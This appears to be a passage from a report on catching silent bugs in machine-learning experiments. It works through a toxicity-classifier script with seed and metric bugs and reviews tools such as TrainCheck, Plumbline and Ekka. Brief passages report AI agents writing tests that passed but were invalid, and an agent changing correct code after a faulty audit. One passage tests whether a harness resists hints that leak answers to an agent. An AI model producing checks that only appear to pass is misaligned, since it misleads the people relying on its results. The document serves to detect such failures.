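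The experiment has less protection against a good method that scores zero because of a bug. The overall score is a geometric mean across several safety tests, so a zero on one test makes the overall score zero, even if the method closes 60% of the gap to a perfect score on a second test and 50% on a third. The experiment also included ideas from human researchers on seven of the problems. On three of those, no human idea that preserved the model's general abilities scored above zero. The ideas may not have worked, but a coding mistake could have had the same effect. The researchers had no chance to revise their ideas after seeing the results, while the agents' best method came from about 150 scored attempts.

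## Which tests expose a silent bug before the result is believed?

A positive control shows that an experiment can detect an effect, but other parts of the code can still be wrong. Several other tests can catch these faults, though each misses some kinds of bug.

Suppose an agent trains a classifier to spot toxic messages and tests it on 900 harmless messages and 100 toxic ones. The paper will report recall averaged over the two classes, from five training runs with different seeds. The script has two familiar bugs:

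```python
scores = []
for seed in range(5):
    model = train(train_set, seed=config.seed)        # should be seed=seed
    predicted = model.predict(test_set.texts)
    scores.append(recall_score(test_set.labels, predicted,
                               average="micro"))      # should be "macro"
print(f"{np.mean(scores):.1%} ± {np.std(scores):.1%}")
```

In each run, the classifier gets 882 of the harmless messages and 40 of the toxic ones right. Recall is 98% for one class and 40% for the other, so the average is 69%. The script pools the messages instead and prints "92.2% ± 0.0%". Seven tests would give these results:

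| Test | Correct script | This script | Bug exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work out a four-message case by hand | 50% | 75% | Metric |
| Fit eight messages perfectly | 100% | 100% | Neither |
| Train on shuffled labels | about 50% | about 90% | Metric |
| Put the test messages in another order | no change | no change | Neither |
| Include every harmless test message twice | no change | rises to 94.9% | Metric |
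| Score the same predictions with a second program | 69.0% | 92.2% | Metric |
| Compare the starting weights of the five runs | all different | all identical | Seed |

### Working out a small case by hand

In a known-answer test, the tester makes up a case small enough to solve by hand and compares the answer with the program's. For example, a tester could check a script meant to report average recall across classes by using three harmless messages, one toxic message, and a classifier that calls them all harmless. Recall is 3/3 for the harmless class and 0/1 for the toxic class, so the script should report 50%. If it reports 75%, the share of messages classified correctly, it has a bug.

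With two messages of each kind, both formulas would give 50% and the test would miss the bug, so the tester needs a case where the likely mistakes give different answers. *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation* (Ahmadi Achachlouei, 2026) describes a harness for checking a made-up credit-scoring model. One version of the model, which sorted borrowers into categories with low-precision arithmetic, passed an early test plan. It failed on 7 of the 40 inputs in a later plan, which included values at and right next to the category boundaries.

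### Fitting a few examples

A tester can also train the model on a handful of examples to check that it can get them all right. If it can't, something in the training code is probably broken. The toxicity script passes this test, because a classifier that gets every example right scores 100% on either metric.

*torchtest2* injected 17 kinds of bug into 191 working models that had not been used to develop the tool. Fitting one batch caught 22% of the bugs, while the tool's 18 checks together caught 78%. In an earlier set of 103 models, fitting one batch caught 89% of the cases with a learning rate of zero, but none of the cases where the model ignored the padding mask, because the loss still fell.

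The 78% applies only to bugs in or close to the model. *torchtest2* also examined nine real silent bugs from the programming forum Stack Overflow, and its checks could catch only three. The other six were in the surrounding code. In one, the program shuffled the inputs and the labels separately. Both bugs in the toxicity script are also in the surrounding code.

### Shuffling the labels

If the tester shuffles the training labels, the classifier has nothing to learn, so its score on the real test labels should fall to chance. Chance is 50% for recall averaged over the two classes, because a classifier that flags a fraction *f* of messages regardless of content has a recall of *f* on toxic messages and 1 − *f* on harmless ones. But most of the shuffled labels are "harmless", so the classifier will probably flag almost nothing, and the script will print about 90% instead of 50%.

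The tester has to calculate the chance level for the metric named in the paper. A tester who assumes that chance is 90% because 90% of the messages are harmless would miss the bug.

Shuffling the labels can also reveal a data leak, if it happens early enough. In the program that learned to tell whether two concert recordings were of the same song, the same recordings appeared in training and test pairs. If the tester gives each recording a random song title before the program forms the pairs, a program that memorises recordings can still score above chance, which exposes the leak. If the tester instead shuffles the labels of the finished pairs, memorising recordings no longer helps and the leak stays hidden.

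### Relations that should hold

Reordering the test messages should not change any ordinary metric. Checking this would catch a program that sorts one list and then pairs predictions with the wrong labels, but it would miss this script's use of pooled recall, which doesn't depend on order. A better test for this script uses the metric's definition. Including each harmless message twice should not change recall averaged over classes, but it raises pooled recall to (1,764 + 40) / 1,900, or 94.9%.

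A related test exposes the repeated seed by checking whether changing the seed changes the model's starting weights and the order of the training examples. Comparing these is better than comparing the final scores, which can differ slightly even when the seed is the same.

*torchtest2* found a bug in GCViT, an image classifier in the public library timm, by replacing one picture in a batch and checking the outputs for the rest. Those outputs should not depend on the other pictures in the batch, but they changed. The code should have repeated each picture's data for all of that picture's sections, in the order 1, 1, 2, 2. Instead it used the order 1, 2, 1, 2, so some sections received data from a different picture. The loss and accuracy curves showed no sign of the bug.

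Correct code can break a relation. *torchtest2* also flagged CLIP, a model whose output is supposed to compare every image with every text in the batch.

### Writing it twice

A second programmer can write the same calculation from the paper's description, without seeing the original code, and compare the two versions output by output. For the toxicity script, a second implementation of the metric gives 69.0%. Both implementations score the same predictions, so one of the implementations must be wrong. To find the repeated seed, the second programmer would also have to rewrite the training loop.

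A test that compares only final decisions can miss a bug. In one of Ahmadi Achachlouei's planted errors, a borrower who had used exactly 80% of their credit was assigned to the wrong category, which made the estimated chance of default 4.6 percentage points too low. The correct and faulty versions of the model both rejected the borrower, so only comparing the estimates revealed the error.

*Plumbline*, Amazon's system for checking language-model training, compares each part of a run with a reference that the code under test did not produce. Such comparisons were the first to find 29 of its 32 silent problems, while checks on whether whole runs trained stably were the first to find only one.

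In one of the remaining cases, software loaded OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with some weight matrices transposed. The matrices were square, so their sizes still matched. The loss started at 17.08 instead of 1.48, but then it fell, and the run passed the stability checks. An agent noticed the fault while reading the code, and comparing one training step with the reference confirmed it.

Two implementations can contain the same misunderstanding, as can an agent's code and the tests it writes for that code. If one language model writes both versions of a metric and takes "average recall" to mean pooled recall, both will give 92.2%. Running the same code on different hardware is an even weaker comparison. *Plumbline* cites a study in which comparing CPU and GPU results missed 30 of 31 silent bugs.

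A different model may make different mistakes. In OpenAI's field report on scientific software, Li and colleagues describe a project in which Claude Code and Codex took turns writing and reviewing. The people running it thought each agent caught errors the other missed, but they did not measure this. Using two models doesn't help if both misread a vague description in the same way. A test case worked out by hand can expose the misreading if the person who works it out knows what the paper should report.

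### Rules checked during training

In 2022, a bug in DeepSpeed affected the training of BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter language model. Some layers had identical copies on several GPUs, but the software limited the size of the gradient on only one GPU. The copies drifted apart for ten days before anyone noticed. The loss looked normal, but a check that the copies were still equal would have failed almost immediately.

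Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training with Confidence*, built TrainCheck to find such rules automatically. It works in four steps:

1. It runs example programs that are known to work and records their function calls and the changes to the model.
2. It proposes rules from templates, such as "these two values stay equal" or "this call always changes the weights".
3. It works out when each rule applies, and discards those for which it can't find a clear condition.
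4. It checks the remaining rules while a new program trains.

Jiang and colleagues reproduced 20 real silent errors, mostly from human-written public code. TrainCheck caught 18 of them within one training step of the fault taking effect. Monitors that tracked the loss, accuracy and gradient size caught two. Such monitors can fail because a buggy program's loss curve can stay close to that of a correct one for many steps, as in an example from *TTrace* (2025).

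One of the 18 errors was a seed shared between data-loading processes. A similar rule is that every run must receive a new seed, and the toxicity script would break it on its second run. But rules about training don't detect the wrong metric, because the script computes it after training.

TrainCheck doesn't track ordinary Python numbers, so it missed a run that stopped early because the software had miscalculated the number of steps. It also raises false alarms. Fewer than 2% of the rules it learned from five or six example programs failed on correct code, but it may check many rules, so there can still be a lot to read. In one faulty program, 52 of the 100 violations it reported were real signs of the bug.

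### Comparison with a trusted system

Fast software for running language models can also have silent bugs, which worsen the answers in every experiment that uses it. In one case, vLLM ran Google's Gemma 3 with the wrong attention setting in some layers. Accuracy on a standard benchmark dropped by nearly 30%, and developers spent months looking for the cause in the wrong places.

Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EKKA*, present a tool that locates such faults by comparing the suspect program with a slower, trusted one, often Hugging Face's Transformers. Both run the same model on the same prompts. An agent works out which parts of the two programs correspond and writes code to line up their outputs. For each pair of parts, the tool then calculates

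*R* = ‖*X* − *Y*‖ / ‖*X*′ − *Y*‖,

where *X* is the suspect program's output, *Y* is the trusted program's output in full precision, and *X*′ is the trusted program's output in the lower precision that is normally used. If rounding is the only difference, *R* is close to 1. The tool looks for the first part after which *R* stays above 1.5. Among the faulty parts that Gu and colleagues measured, the smallest *R* was 3.13.

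In tests on 17 real bugs, Ekka named up to three suspects each time, and the faulty part was among them in 80% of single attempts. It also located four open bugs, all of which the developers confirmed. However, someone has to notice that the answers are poor before running Ekka, and a trusted version has to exist for comparison. Comparing with a trusted library wouldn't help with the toxicity script, which already uses scikit-learn's metric but with the wrong type of average.

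*TrainVerify* (2025) uses mathematical proof instead of testing to verify that a plan for splitting training across many processors is equivalent to the original description of the model. An error in that description would not make the proof fail.

### When every check passes

Suppose an agent tests the toxicity script by fitting eight messages, reordering the test set and working out a case with equal classes. The script passes all three tests and still has both bugs.

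Ahmadi Achachlouei's harness had the same problem on a larger scale. Its purpose is to measure whether an AI agent adds anything to a bank's automatic checks of a credit model. Successive versions passed 15 of 15, 41 of 41 and 62 of 62 of their own checks, although they contained nine defects between them. One was a comparison that never ran the program under test, which in miniature might look like this:

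```python
def same_output(candidate, reference, inputs):
    expected = [reference(x) for x in inputs]
    actual = [reference(x) for x in inputs]      # should call candidate
    return actual == expected                    # always true
```

In another defect, the program under test reused the reference's code, so their outputs could hardly differ. A third defect left missing answers out of the error rate. Ahmadi Achachlouei found the defects in AI-assisted design reviews, not through the checks. No AI agent had taken the test yet, so the defects did not distort any agent's published score.

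The number of checks in a test suite matters less than the share of bugs they catch. Suppose 20% of scripts have a bug. If a suite catches 78% of bugs, a script that passes still has about a 5% chance of having one. If the suite catches only 22%, that chance is 16%. A suite that never runs the script leaves the chance at 20%, whether it contains 15 checks or 62.

To estimate that share, a tester can plant bugs and see whether the suite fails. In the toxicity experiment, the tester could correct the script, then change "macro" back to "micro" and rerun the three tests. They would still pass, so they can't detect this mistake.

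Ahmadi Achachlouei recreated the nine defects as sixteen deliberate faults. Three went undetected until the suite gained checks aimed at them. The current suite catches all sixteen, but its author already knew about the faults they are based on, so the result doesn't show how well the suite would catch a new one. In a further trial, all 64 checks passed each of three reworded hints that revealed the right answer to an agent.

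A test suite also needs testing on correct code. An early version of *torchtest2* passed its own tests but reported failures in 21 of 103 working models. After the suite was repaired, it reported failures in four, one of which was the real bug in GCViT. False alarms can cause damage when agents act on them. In one project in OpenAI's report, a faulty audit led an agent to change correct code.

### Who supplied the right answers?

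The eight projects in OpenAI's report show how much these checks depend on an outside standard.

| Project | What the result had to match | Who set up the check |
|---|---|---|
| MHCflurry (predicts targets for immune cells) | Predictions from the released models | People |
| rustar-aligner (rewrite of STAR) | STAR's result for each RNA sequence | People |
| RustQC (quality checks on RNA data) | Output of the tools it replaced | People |
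| HelixForge (adds mutations to DNA data) | The mutations it was meant to insert | People |
| hifiasm (assembles genomes) | Thresholds fixed in advance | People |
| cyvcf2 (reads files of genetic variants) | Unchanged handling of the files | People |
| bayesm (Bayesian statistics) | Estimates from the original package | People |
| HI.SIM (simulates DNA data) | Identical output from the original program | Agent |

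In HI.SIM, the original program supplied the correct outputs, so the agent never had to decide what they were. In another project, on data compression, an agent wrote tests that passed but weren't valid, and a person found the faults by reading the code. The contributors chose and described their own projects, so the report can't show how often agents write invalid tests.

A comparison with a reference also has to cover every property that matters. The agreement of more than 99.8% between rustar-aligner and STAR covered five properties of each result, but not the quality scores. When the contributors ran rustar-aligner in a full analysis pipeline, they found that it had added 33 to those scores, which doubled the reported average.

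### When there is nothing to compare with

When part of a run has no trusted reference, *Plumbline* gives no verdict, which is better than recording a pass. A new experiment can still be tested with hand-worked cases, shuffled labels, relations and intervention checks, because none of them requires knowing the result in advance.

Simulated data can test a whole analysis against a known answer. The bayesm project did this with simulation-based calibration. The tester draws true values at random from the range the statistical model assumes, simulates data from them and runs the analysis on each dataset. The resulting intervals should contain the true values at their stated rate. For example, 90% intervals should contain the true value in about 90 of 100 simulations. If they contain it in only 60, the code is probably wrong.

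The statistical methods that agents added to bayesm gave averages that looked plausible, but simulation-based calibration and other diagnostics showed that the methods were defective. The contributors then corrected them. Simulation-based calibration can still miss a mistake that appears in both the simulator and the analysis, which is a particular risk if the same agent writes both.

### What the tests cost

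*torchtest2* takes about a second on a typical small model. A shuffled-label test requires one more training run, which adds about a fifth to the computation in a five-run experiment. TrainCheck usually slows training by less than 2%. Deriving its rules took up to 38 hours on one machine, but they can be reused for similar programs.

Ekka costs about $30 per diagnosis. That is a small expense for software that many laboratories share, but it is five times the average cost of a paper written by Sakana's agent ($6). Getting a new program's output to closely match an existing program's can take much longer than writing the new program. The first version of RustQC took days, and getting its output to match took another month.

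For the toxicity script, the four-message case and the comparison of starting weights would take a few minutes and expose both bugs.
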